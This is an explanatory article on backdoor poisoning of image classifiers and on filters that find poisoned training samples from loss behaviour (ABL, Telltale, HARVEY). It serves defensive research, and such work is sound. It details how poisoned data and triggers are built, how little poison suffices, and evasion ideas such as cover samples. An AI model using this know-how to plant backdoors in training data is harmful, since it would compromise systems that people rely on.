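# Finding poisoned training samples by overfitting a model to the backdoor, and the cost of false positives

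## Backdoor poisoning and what a data filter has to do

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. In backdoor poisoning, an attacker plants the backdoor by slipping altered samples into the training data, without touching the model itself. One family of defences trains a throwaway model that fits the trigger and little else, uses it to find the altered samples, and deletes them before training the real model. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

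In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the attack its standard form. In one experiment, they pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto training pictures of stop signs and labelled those pictures as speed-limit signs. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data.

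### How 500 images plant a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane and bird. Its training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 per class. Suppose an attacker takes 500 images from the nine classes other than airplane, adds a small black-and-white patch to the corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". These are the poisoned samples, and the remaining 49,500 are clean. The poison rate, the poisoned share of the training set, is 1%. Airplane is the target class, the label the attacker wants the trained model to give.

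Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its predictions agree with the labels. In a patched frog image labelled "airplane", only the patch supports the label, since all 500 altered images share both the patch and the label. Weights that treat the patch as strong evidence for "airplane" therefore reduce the error on all 500 images at once, without increasing it on clean images, because none of those has the patch. The network learns one rule for classifying images by their content and another for answering "airplane" if the patch is there. It usually learns the patch rule first, because that rule is much simpler.

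An attacker needs fewer than five hundred images. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reproduced the patch attack on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the training set, were enough. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used about 50 poisoned images to plant a working backdoor in a face-recognition system with around 600,000 training images.

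Ordinary testing misses the backdoor. A developer checks a classifier on held-out images, and none of them has the patch, so the backdoor is never triggered. Gu and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits by building 90 backdoored networks, one for each pairing of a true digit with a false one. Their error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without poisoned data, and sometimes slightly lower. On digits with the trigger, they failed to give the attacker's answer at most 0.09% of the time. Testing on images with the trigger would expose the backdoor, but only the attacker knows what the trigger looks like.

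### Who controls what

Data filters defend against an attacker who can change training samples and their labels but not the training process or the finished model. According to *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), this attacker could be a malicious data curator, a malicious crowdworker, or anyone who has compromised a source of the data.

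Researchers make different assumptions about how much this attacker knows. The face-recognition attack was designed for an attacker with no knowledge of the model or the other training data, such as one dishonest member of a data-collection team. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, assume a much stronger attacker who can alter up to half of the dataset and knows the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the defences that might be in use. It is safer to judge a filter against the stronger attacker, because attackers can read published defences.

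The defender owns the dataset and can do anything with it, including training any number of models on it. Qi and colleagues call this a "home field" advantage because the attacker can no longer interfere after handing over the poisoned data. The defender doesn't have to train a good classifier, since a model that classifies frogs and trucks badly but responds strongly to the patch is still very useful as a detector. The defender uses this scoring model only to score each training sample, then discards it.

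The defender lacks knowledge of the attack. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, assume no information about how many samples are poisoned or how they are distributed. They point out that the dataset may be entirely clean, in which case a filter can only remove good data. Some methods reduce the problem with a clean reference set, a small collection of samples that the defender trusts to be free of poison. Qi and colleagues use between 250 and 2,000 such images for CIFAR-10. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, use no reference set, a setting they consider the most practical but also exceptionally difficult.

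### The attacks that filters face

The patch in the running example is a BadNets attack, which pastes one fixed pattern in one place. The Trojan attack also uses a fixed pattern, but computes it from an existing network. In *Trojaning attack on neural networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) worked backwards through the network to generate a trigger suited to it, then retrained the network to respond to that trigger. Researchers who later tested data filters put the Trojan pattern into the training images, as with any other poisoning attack.

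Blend, from Chen, Liu and colleagues' face-recognition work, spreads the trigger over the whole picture. Each pixel of the poisoned image is αk + (1 − α)x, where x is the pixel in the original image and k is the matching pixel in the trigger image. With α at 0.1, each pixel is one tenth trigger, so a cartoon of Hello Kitty, one of the triggers they tried, shows faintly over the photograph.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) distorts the image instead of adding anything to it. Its trigger is a slight warp, made by applying the same smooth field of small displacements to every image. People are poor at noticing such distortions. Viewers misjudged the warped images and their clean counterparts 28% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% for the older triggers tested.

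Two other attacks give every image its own trigger. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) introduces the Dynamic attack, also called IAB, which trains a second network to generate a different pattern for each image and trains the classifier to ignore patterns made for other images. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces ISSBA, also called SSBA, which uses an encoder network to hide a short string of text in each image as invisible noise. The string stays the same, but the noise differs from image to image. ISSBA needs only altered training data. WaNet and Dynamic, as first published, also let the attacker run the training, so a filter can be used against them only in versions that confine the attack to the dataset.

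All of these are dirty-label attacks in their usual form, meaning that the poisoned samples have false labels. Someone who looked through enough of the images labeled "airplane" would find frogs among them. Clean-label attacks remove that clue by altering only images that already belong to the target class. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) describes one such attack, SIG, which adds a faint signal to the images and leaves their labels alone. For traffic signs, the signal is a sinusoidal ripple of brightness. The attack needs many poisoned images, and on handwritten digits it weakened rapidly once fewer than 20% of the target class carried the signal.

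The reason for that drawback also explains the other clean-label attack, CL. A network can recognise a patched airplane from its wings, so it has little need for the patch. When Turner and colleagues only stamped their patch on correctly labelled images, the attack failed. Even with a quarter of the target class patched, it exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten classes. They then distorted each image slightly before adding the patch, which made the image hard to classify by its content, so the network relied on the patch. With 75 images treated this way, the attack exceeded 50% success on half of the classes.

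Clean-label papers often give the poisoning rate as a share of one class, which is easy to misread as a share of the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, 6% of a class is only 0.6% of the dataset.

### Loss, and how to measure a filter

Most detectors in this family start from training loss, which measures how badly a model's prediction fits a sample's label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label attached to the sample. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99, 2.3 when p is 0.1 (a uniform guess among ten classes), and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset.

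Loss is measured against the label in the dataset, even if that label is false. A patched frog labelled "airplane" has a low loss when the model predicts "airplane", so the same image can have a high or low loss depending on which model scores it. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and ran it over a 50,000-image training set with 100 poisoned samples. Because the classifier had not been trained on the patch, it tended to give the falsely labelled poisoned samples a high loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned samples. A scoring model overfitted to the backdoor fits the patch strongly and the ordinary task poorly, so it instead gives the poisoned samples low loss and most clean samples high loss.

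Whichever score it uses, the filter flags some samples for removal and keeps the rest. The table below shows the outcome for the running example, using rates that Qi and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 for their detector against a patch attack designed to evade detection.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Clean | 1,386 | 48,114 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,866 | 48,134 | 50,000 |

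The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of poisoned samples that the filter flags, here 480 of 500, or 96%. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags, here 1,386 of 49,500, or 2.8%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, here 480 of 1,866, or about 26%. Even with a false positive rate of only 2.8%, roughly three of every four discarded images were harmless, because clean images outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1 in this example. Precision falls further as the poison rate drops. Turner and colleagues' inspection of 300 images had a true positive rate of 20%, a false positive rate of about 0.6% and a precision of about 7%.

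Two more measures apply to the model that the defender then trains on the remaining images. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from outside the target class that it assigns to the target class. In the running example, one would remove the 1,000 airplanes from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, add the patch to the other 9,000, and count how many the model classifies as airplanes. The airplanes are excluded because "airplane" is the correct label for them with or without the patch. Even a model without a backdoor will not have an attack success rate of exactly zero, since it will misclassify an occasional bird as an airplane.

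A filter with a high true positive rate can still leave the backdoor in place. If it catches 85% of the 500 poisoned images, 75 remain, which was enough for Turner and colleagues to implant a backdoor.

### Filtering among the other defences

Filtering acts on the dataset, while several other kinds of defence act on a model. Some of those suit people who never see the training data.

Some defenses inspect a finished model for signs of a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Bolun Wang and colleagues, searches for the smallest pattern for each class that makes the model assign any image to that class. If one class needs an abnormally small pattern, that pattern is probably a trigger. Other defenses leave the model unchanged and block triggered inputs at run time. STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019, overlays other pictures on an incoming image and checks whether the predictions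 vary. If they stay fixed on one class, the image probably contains a trigger. A third approach is to repair the model. Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* instead changes the training so that the model unlearns the link between trigger and target class.

A data filter can't help someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger, which is why Nguyen and Tran leave training-data defences out of both their papers. For someone who holds the data, filtering has an advantage over repairing a trained model. Qi and colleagues point out that a cleaned dataset can be used to train any later model, whatever its architecture or training algorithm. The defender can clean the data with a small network and then train a large one of a quite different design on the result. Repairing a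 model leaves the poison in the dataset, so the next training run can reintroduce the backdoor.

A filter that finds only some of the poisoned samples can still help other defences. Li, Koren and colleagues isolated the 1% of a training set that looked most suspicious and used it to make a model unlearn a backdoor when half of the data was poisoned.

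## Why the trigger is learned first, and how early loss exposes it

A network trained on the patched CIFAR-10 images usually learns the patch rule before it can tell an airplane from a bird. In 2021, Li and colleagues based a defence on this, called Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL). They began with an experiment that later papers often revisit, in which they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and trained a small network, WideResNet-16-1, normally on each poisoned dataset. After every epoch (one full pass through the training data), they compared the average loss on poisoned samples with the average loss on clean ones.

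Six of the attacks were BadNets, Trojan, Blend, Dynamic, SIG and CL. The other three, FC, DFST and LBA, target the network's internal representation of an image rather than its pixels. Loss fell faster on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones for all nine attacks. After two epochs, loss on the poisoned samples was almost zero for every attack except SIG, FC and LBA. It fell faster for more successful attacks, and also when the poison rate of BadNets was raised from 1% to 5% and then 10%.

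The 10% poison rate makes the attack easier to detect. Li and colleagues also found that four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 come close to 100% success at a rate of 0.5%, so a careful attacker would poison far fewer samples, which would leave a weaker signal.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), which compares many attacks and defences under common conditions, confirms the general pattern but reports cases where the loss on BadNets samples fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones. The likely reason is that developers randomly crop and flip training images to improve accuracy, and this data augmentation can damage a small trigger patch. Li and colleagues switched augmentation off when they planted their backdoors because it weakens them. A defender who wants to see the loss on poisoned samples fall faster should also switch it off when training the scoring model, as Zhao and Wressnegger do while they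 search for poison.

### Why a constant pattern is easier to fit

At each training step, the gradient determines how every weight should change to reduce the loss on a small batch of samples. The patched images share a patch and a label, so their contributions to the gradient are nearly the same and add up. Clean frog images differ in pose, colour and background, so their contributions partly cancel out, and the network can't fit them all until it learns what frogs have in common.

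Gradient measurements agree with this account. In *BackdoorBench*, the average gradient was much larger on poisoned samples than on clean ones at every poison rate tested, especially in the early epochs.

Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily give up this advantage, because the model has to learn the backdoor from a small number of samples, so the trigger must be easy to learn. An attacker who makes the trigger harder to learn will need more poisoned samples or have to accept a lower success rate. This describes most attacks well, though some later ones use triggers that are no easier to learn than the real task.

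Recent theory helps explain why a backdoor needs so few poisoned samples. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a single neuron trained on two overlapping clouds of points. They calculated how strong the trigger, α, must be for the attack to succeed when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. If the neuron can't adapt its features to the data, α must grow as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned samples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can adapt, it develops a dedicated trigger detector and α grows only as π^(−1/4), so the same reduction requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong.

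The exact solution assumes that the neuron's feature lines up perfectly with the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the neuron by gradient descent, the overlap reached 60% to 95% of its maximum. Full neural networks on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image datasets showed the same gap between fixed and adaptable features. The theory covers how much poison an attack needs and doesn't predict when the network learns the trigger.

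### High confidence on poisoned samples

The loss is −log p, so a low loss means high confidence in the sample's label. In *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that a successful attack generally needs high confidence on its poisoned training samples, and they support this with a theorem and experiments.

The theorem compares a clean classifier g with a backdoored classifier g_a:

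R(g_a) − R(g) ≤ C + 2 Σ_z a_z Σ_i |ℓ(g(x_i), z) − ℓ(g_a(x_i), t)|

Here R is expected loss, and C collects terms that depend on the model's complexity and the number of samples. The outer sum runs over the classes z, and a_z is the share of class z that the attacker poisons. The inner sum runs over the poisoned samples x_i from that class. Each term is the difference between the sample's loss under the clean classifier with the true label z and its loss under the backdoored classifier with the target label t. Wang and colleagues treat a large left-hand side as a sign that the attack can succeed. If there are few poisoned samples and their loss hardly changes, the right-hand side is small, so a strong attack is unlikely.

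This argument is only suggestive. The formula contains absolute differences, so it doesn't show that poisoned samples end up with higher confidence than clean ones. The argument also assumes the trigger is too small to matter, and the link between the formula's left-hand side and attack success is an interpretation.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues raised the poison rate of a BadNets attack in small steps. When attack success reached 85%, average confidence was 0.95 on poisoned samples and 0.92 on clean samples of the target class. They then tuned six attacks to exceed 95% success, and in each case most poisoned samples had higher confidence than the clean ones.

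A difference of 0.03 is too small to use directly. When Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal representations of high-confidence and low-confidence samples, the test wrongly reported backdoors in clean models for CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset. Their detector, DTInspector, magnifies the difference. For each class, it takes the 50 samples with the highest confidence and the 50 with the lowest. It searches for a small patch that makes the network assign the high-confidence samples to another class, then puts the same patch on the low-confidence samples and counts how many also change class.

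In a clean class, a patch that changes the classification of high-confidence samples usually does the same to low-confidence ones. In the target class, most high-confidence samples contain the trigger, so the easiest way to change their classification is to cover it. The same patch has little effect on the target class's low-confidence samples, which have no trigger. A class is therefore suspect if the patch changes the classification of unusually few low-confidence samples. DTInspector, which uses this test, was correct in 20 of 21 combinations of attack and dataset.

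DTInspector is designed to detect backdoored models, but it can also filter data. Wang and colleagues put the patch on every training sample of the suspect class, deleted those whose classification changed, and retrained. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 96.3% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.7%. When several triggers led to several target classes, they had to delete samples repeatedly, and clean accuracy fell from 84.3% to 70.1%.

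### Fitting the shortcut and memorising the data

Overfitting usually means memorisation. A large network trained for long enough can fit almost every training sample, including those it can't classify by any general rule. Clean and poisoned samples then both have a loss near zero, so loss no longer separates them.

A network that has overfitted to the backdoor has learned a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the label without being part of the real task. It has learned little else so far, so its loss is still lower on poisoned samples than on clean ones. A defender wants a scoring model in this state, but ordinary training passes through it quickly.

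To measure how well early loss identifies poisoned samples, Li and colleagues trained normally for 20 epochs on data with a 10% BadNets poison rate, then took the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. Only 26% of those samples were poisoned on CIFAR-10, and 21% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, 89% were poisoned. A random draw would give 10%.

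Li and colleagues give two reasons why deleting the low-loss samples early, say at the fifth epoch, doesn't work. First, their loss curves show averages, and some individual poisoned samples still have a high loss at that point. The Trojan and Dynamic attacks can succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned samples, so the ones left behind may be enough. Second, if the defender waits for the remaining poisoned samples to reach a low loss, many clean samples will also have a low loss, and the filter becomes inaccurate.

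Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, add that classes differ in average loss. Clean images from an easy class can therefore rank alongside poisoned images.

### How Anti-Backdoor Learning works

ABL tries to hold the network in the useful state by letting it fit the trigger while preventing it from fitting clean samples closely. For the first 20 epochs, it replaces the ordinary loss ℓ of each sample with

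sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where γ is a threshold that Li and colleagues set to 0.5. The sign is +1 when the loss is above the threshold and −1 when it is below. Above the threshold, training proceeds as usual. Below it, the network minimises −ℓ, which means that it raises the loss. Li and colleagues call this local gradient ascent.

An untrained network gives a clean image of a frog a probability of about 0.1 of being "frog", its correct label, so the loss is 2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.45, the loss falls to 0.8. This is still above 0.5, so training continues to reduce it. At a probability of 0.67, the loss is 0.4, which is below 0.5, so the sign flips and the next update raises the loss. The image's loss therefore keeps hovering around 0.5.

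A patched frog labelled "airplane" also starts at 2.3, and its loss follows the same formula. But thousands of other samples reinforce the patch rule, so the frog's loss can drop past 0.5 to around 0.01 within a few updates. Li and colleagues attribute the separation to this speed. The form of cross-entropy probably helps too, because the size of its gradient with respect to the network's score for a label is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the label's predicted probability. That factor is 0.33 for the clean frog at a probability of 0.67 but only 0.01 for the patched frog at 0.99, so the reversed update that holds the clean frog near the threshold barely moves the patched one.

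Li and colleagues also tried flooding, an existing technique for reducing memorisation that stops the training loss from reaching zero. It isolated poisoned samples about as well.

After 20 epochs, ABL ranks the samples by loss and isolates the lowest 1%, or 500 images on CIFAR-10. With γ at 0.5 or above, every isolated sample on all three datasets was poisoned, which raised precision on CIFAR-10 from 26% to 100%. Li and colleagues give exact figures only for BadNets, the easiest of these attacks to plant, at a 10% poison rate. The isolation step takes about four minutes on CIFAR-10, less than 10% of their normal training time.

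The price of this precision is recall. The dataset contains 5,000 poisoned images and ABL isolates 500, so even a perfect ranking finds only 10% of the poison:

maximum recall = isolated share ÷ poison rate = 1% ÷ 10% = 10%

Removing the samples with the lowest early loss is not a useful way to filter a dataset. When Li and colleagues deleted the isolated 1% and retrained from scratch, attack success stayed at 100%. Isolating 20% and retraining on the rest lowered it to 11.2%, but discarded 10,000 images, at least half of them clean.

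ABL gets around the limit by using the isolated samples for unlearning. The network first trains for 60 more epochs on the whole dataset to recover its accuracy. In the last 20 epochs, it minimises the average loss on the 49,500 remaining samples minus the average loss on the 500 isolated ones, so it learns to misclassify the isolated samples. These have the same trigger and target class as the 4,500 poisoned samples still in the data, so unlearning them largely removes the link between trigger and class for the rest too. Attack success for BadNets fell from 100% to 3.0%, and clean accuracy was 86.1%, slightly higher than without the defence. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 7.7%.

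Unlearning repairs one model but leaves the dataset poisoned. Chen and colleagues' progressive isolation uses ABL's small, precise sample to build a filter with high recall. It treats the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as clean. It then finds the parts of the network that respond most differently to the two groups, scores every sample by those responses, and splits the dataset into poisoned and clean samples. It repeats this eight times, each time adding the samples classified as clean to the clean group. On CIFAR-10, with a 5% poison rate for most attacks, Chen and colleagues report an average recall of 99.95% and a false positive rate of 0.06%.

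### Later tests of ABL

Zhao and Wressnegger retested ABL against six attacks: BadNets, Trojan, Blend, CL, Dynamic and WaNet. They did this while evaluating their own method, HARVEY, which trains a model to learn little except the backdoor. The table gives their reported averages and the worst single result.

| Dataset and network | Average attack success | Worst attack | Average clean accuracy, undefended → ABL |
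|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 5.54% | Blend, 10.27% | 89.64% → 82.82% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 11.23% | WaNet, 55.81% | 93.73% → 88.49% |
| GTSRB, WideResNet-16-1 | 7.81% | Blend, 31.67% | 96.65% → 94.11% |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 34.83% | WaNet, 99.92% | 97.25% → 93.30% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet34 | 16.95% | Blend, 99.99% | 57.02% → 47.17% |

ABL still stopped most of the attacks. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a larger network than the one in the original experiment, every attack except WaNet succeeded less than 7% of the time. But the failures were severe and hard to predict. WaNet succeeded 4.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 with the small network and 55.8% with the larger one. Clean accuracy also fell by several percentage points in every setting, whereas Li and colleagues had reported almost no loss. These experiments tested isolation and unlearning together, so the results don't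 show which of the two failed.

Zhao and Wressnegger also found that the best γ varies with the attack, because networks learn different triggers at different speeds. If γ is too small, ABL suppresses the backdoor poorly, and if it is too large, the network learns the clean task poorly. They therefore tried six values from 0 to 0.5 for each attack and reported the best result. This favors ABL, because a real defender doesn't have the trigger and so can't measure attack success to choose γ. Li and colleagues had found that γ made little difference to precision once it reached 0.5, but they had tested this only on BadNets.

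### Telltale and the shape of the loss curve

ABL ranks samples by their loss at one point in training and assumes that the poisoned ones will have the lowest. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports two attacks for which this assumption fails. One is a partial backdoor, which responds to the trigger only in images from one chosen class. Its poisoned samples often had a higher loss than clean ones. The other is Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needs to poison only 0.05% of the dataset, or 25 images on CIFAR-10. Its poisoned samples always had a higher average loss than clean ones.

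Their detector, Telltale, makes no assumption about which group has the lower loss. It records the loss of every sample at every epoch and looks for samples whose curves have an unusual shape. It has four steps after ordinary training:

1. Telltale discards the part of each curve before the network converged, which it identifies by the point where loss on a separate validation set levels off. In a 120-epoch run against BadNets, it kept the curve from epoch 93 onwards.
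2. An LSTM, a type of neural network suited to sequences, compresses each remaining curve into a shorter series of numbers to reduce noise.
3. A Fourier transform rewrites that series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Each wave has an amplitude, its strength, and a phase, its position in the cycle.
4. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups samples that lie close together and treats the others as outliers. It doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance, so it can leave a clean dataset in one piece.

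Telltale thus uses losses from late in training, when ABL's signal has mostly vanished. By then, poisoned and clean samples may have similar average losses, but their losses still fluctuate differently from epoch to epoch. When Gao and colleagues used the full loss curves instead, recall on BadNets fell from 99.9% to 90.2% and the false positive rate rose from 0.17% to 2.13%.

The other steps matter even more. Without the Fourier transform, recall was 83.3% and the false positive rate was 40.1%. The transform is reversible and can't add information, so the improvement must come from how amplitude and phase rearrange the distances between samples, which determine the clusters. Replacing DBSCAN with an algorithm that always forms two groups gave a false positive rate of about 51% on a clean dataset.

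The next table shows the main results on CIFAR-10, with precision calculated from the published rates. Adaptive-Blend is an attack designed to evade detection. It includes cover samples, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, to weaken the link between the trigger and the target class.

| Attack | Poison rate | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% | 86% |
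| Blend | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% | 88% |
| WaNet | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% | 96% |
| ISSBA | 1% | 97.20% | 0.23% | 81% |
| Partial backdoor | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% | 76% |
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% | 7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% | 95.33% | 1.97% | 13% |
| No attack | 0% | – | 1.24% | – |

These are strong results for a method that needs no clean reference set, and unlike ABL's 1% isolation, they combine high recall with few false positives. The abstract reports a minimum recall of 95.52% and a maximum false positive rate of 0.61% across all evaluations, but the Adaptive-Blend result misses both bounds, and the false positive rate on the clean dataset is also above 0.61%. Telltale would discard about 620 images from a clean CIFAR-10.

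Telltale also makes different errors from an early-loss filter, which tends to remove easy clean images by mistake because their loss is also low. With WaNet, Telltale wrongly flagged 104 clean images, and the trained network misclassified 61 of them, so most were difficult or noisy. Of the 67 poisoned images Telltale missed, the network didn't assign 40 to the target class, so most of the misses were samples whose trigger the network had failed to learn.

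Any network trained by reducing a loss produces a loss curve, so the method isn't confined to image classification. Gao and colleagues report a recall of 99.4% on film reviews, 94.7% on spoken digits and 100% on a model that estimates age from photographs. *SEEP*, a 2024 defence for text classifiers, also uses changes in predictions over training. *SEEP* found most poisoned samples among those with high average confidence, but also a region where clean and poisoned samples mixed, so it uses the training record only to pick out initial suspects.

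The detector BaDLoss also uses whole loss curves, but it needs some samples known to be clean. It scores each sample by the average distance between its curve and the nearest clean samples' curves (*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, 2024). Telltale uses clustering instead of known clean samples.

Telltale's main drawback is its training time. ABL can isolate suspect samples after 20 epochs, whereas Telltale requires training past convergence before analysing the curves. That took 120 epochs for most of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 400 for Narcissus, and the defender must then also train the LSTM.

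## Training a model to know only the backdoor

ABL keeps its network in the useful state, where it has fitted the trigger but only half learned the real task, for 20 epochs. HARVEY, Zhao and Wressnegger's method, goes much further. It repeatedly trains a scoring model on the samples that look most poisoned and makes it unlearn those that look clean, until the model responds to little but the trigger. Any sample whose label the model still predicts confidently is suspect. The defender doesn't need a clean reference set or a guess at the poison rate.

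### Twenty rounds of learning and unlearning

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with "airplane" as the target class. HARVEY starts by training an ordinary network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs and ranking the images by loss. It marks the 25,000 images with the lowest loss as suspects and provisionally treats the other 25,000 as clean.

This split works even when the loss is only a rough indicator of poison, because HARVEY just needs most of the poisoned samples to fall in the lower half. If all of them do, 20% of the suspects are poisoned, twice the rate in the full dataset, and a network trained only on the suspects will learn the backdoor even more readily.

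HARVEY then discards the first network and trains a new one, the scoring model, in 20 rounds. Each round begins with ten epochs on the suspects, using ABL's sign-flipping loss with γ lowered from 0.5 to 0.01. The sign now flips only when the predicted probability of a sample's label passes 0.99, so the model can fit the suspects very closely. Zhao and Wressnegger keep the flip to limit overfitting to the clean images still among the suspects.

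Next comes one epoch of unlearning on the provisionally clean images. For each of them, the model minimises

−λ · 1[prediction = label] · ℓ

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, λ is 0.01, and the bracketed term is 1 if the model's top answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so without the bracketed term the model could go on improving its objective indefinitely by making wrong answers more wrong. With it, HARVEY leaves a clean frog alone once the model misclassifies it.

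At the end of the round, the updated model scores all 50,000 images, and HARVEY flags those below a fixed cut-off. The half of the flagged images with the lowest loss become the suspects for the next round, and the unflagged images become the next set to unlearn. HARVEY also adds images to any class that has nearly vanished from the suspects, so that each class keeps at least 1% of its original images.

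Each round gives the next a purer training set, which makes the model more specific to the backdoor. When Zhao and Wressnegger tracked this process on a Blend attack, the split was stable from about the tenth round. The loop amplifies whatever is easiest to fit, so an attacker might try to exploit this by adding many copies of one clean image.

After the last round, the flagged images include most of the clean airplanes as well as the poison. To recover some of the airplanes, HARVEY rescores the flagged images with the scoring model as it stood after the first round, when it still separated clean airplanes from poisoned images fairly well. It moves those with a high loss back to the clean set and rejects the rest. The final classifier then trains on the clean set for 100 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy.

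### The score and its cut-off

HARVEY trains its models with cross-entropy but scores samples with a different loss, called reverse cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy compares two probability distributions over the K classes: q, which the label defines, and p, which the model predicts. It is −Σ q(k) log p(k), and because q is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, it reduces to −log p, where p is the probability of the sample's own label. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the two distributions:

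−Σ p(k) log q(k)

This creates a problem, because q(k) is 0 for every class except the labelled one, and log 0 is undefined. Zhao and Wressnegger replace the zeros by a tiny number ε and write C for −log ε. The labelled class contributes −p · log 1 = 0. Each other class contributes p(k) · C, and the probabilities of those classes add up to 1 − p. The score is therefore

C(1 − p)

The score is C(1 − p), where p is the probability the scoring model assigns to the sample's label. It runs from 0, when p is 1, to C, when p is 0. HARVEY flags a sample if its score is below C/2. C cancels from the inequality C(1 − p) < C/2, so HARVEY flags every sample with p > 0.5.

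Zhao and Wressnegger report setting ε to 10⁻⁵, which makes C about 11.51 and C/2 about 5.76, but the cut-off they give, 4.6052, is C/2 for ε = 10⁻⁴. Their plots of the score end at about 9 or 10, which also fits 10⁻⁴. If they did use 10⁻⁵ with that cut-off, the boundary would be at p = 0.6 instead of 0.5. This would make little difference for a scoring model that gives most samples a probability near 0 or 1.

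The choice of loss matters less than Zhao and Wressnegger suggest. They present reverse cross-entropy as one of HARVEY's main advantages because it separates poisoned samples from clean ones more clearly. But if a fixed model assigns probability p to a sample's label, the cross-entropy is −log p and the reverse cross-entropy is C(1 − p). Both fall as p rises, so they rank samples in the same order. The table compares the two losses with C = 9.21.

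| Probability of the sample's label | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 8.29 |
| 0.0067 | 5.00 | 9.15 |
| 0.000001 | 13.82 | 9.21 |

Reverse cross-entropy gives all the badly fitted samples a loss near C, whereas cross-entropy spreads them over a long tail. This makes the gap between them and the well-fitted samples easier to see on a plot, and the fixed range suggests an obvious threshold. However, a threshold of 0.69 on ordinary cross-entropy would flag exactly the same samples.

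Zhao and Wressnegger tested cross-entropy with a cut-off of 5.0, and clean accuracy dropped by between 3.5 and 9.5 percentage points on four attacks. A loss of 5.0 means the model assigns the image's label a probability of 0.0067, well below the 0.1 of a random guess. This version flagged every image above that probability, so it discarded too many clean ones. The experiment compares two cut-offs, so it can't show that one loss ranks samples better than the other.

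They also tried symmetric cross-entropy, a weighted sum of the two losses, with the same cut-off of 5.0. With the usual weights for CIFAR-10, this puts the boundary at a probability of roughly 0.5. Clean accuracy was within 0.4 points of HARVEY's on Blend and Dynamic, but 2.4 points lower on BadNets and 3.7 points lower on WaNet. Small changes in the boundary may grow over 20 rounds, since each split supplies the next round's training data. Variation between training runs could also explain part of the difference.

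Reverse cross-entropy had a different purpose originally. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, introduced it for training accurate classifiers on data with accidental labelling errors. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other classes, the expected reverse loss R becomes

(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · R + ηC

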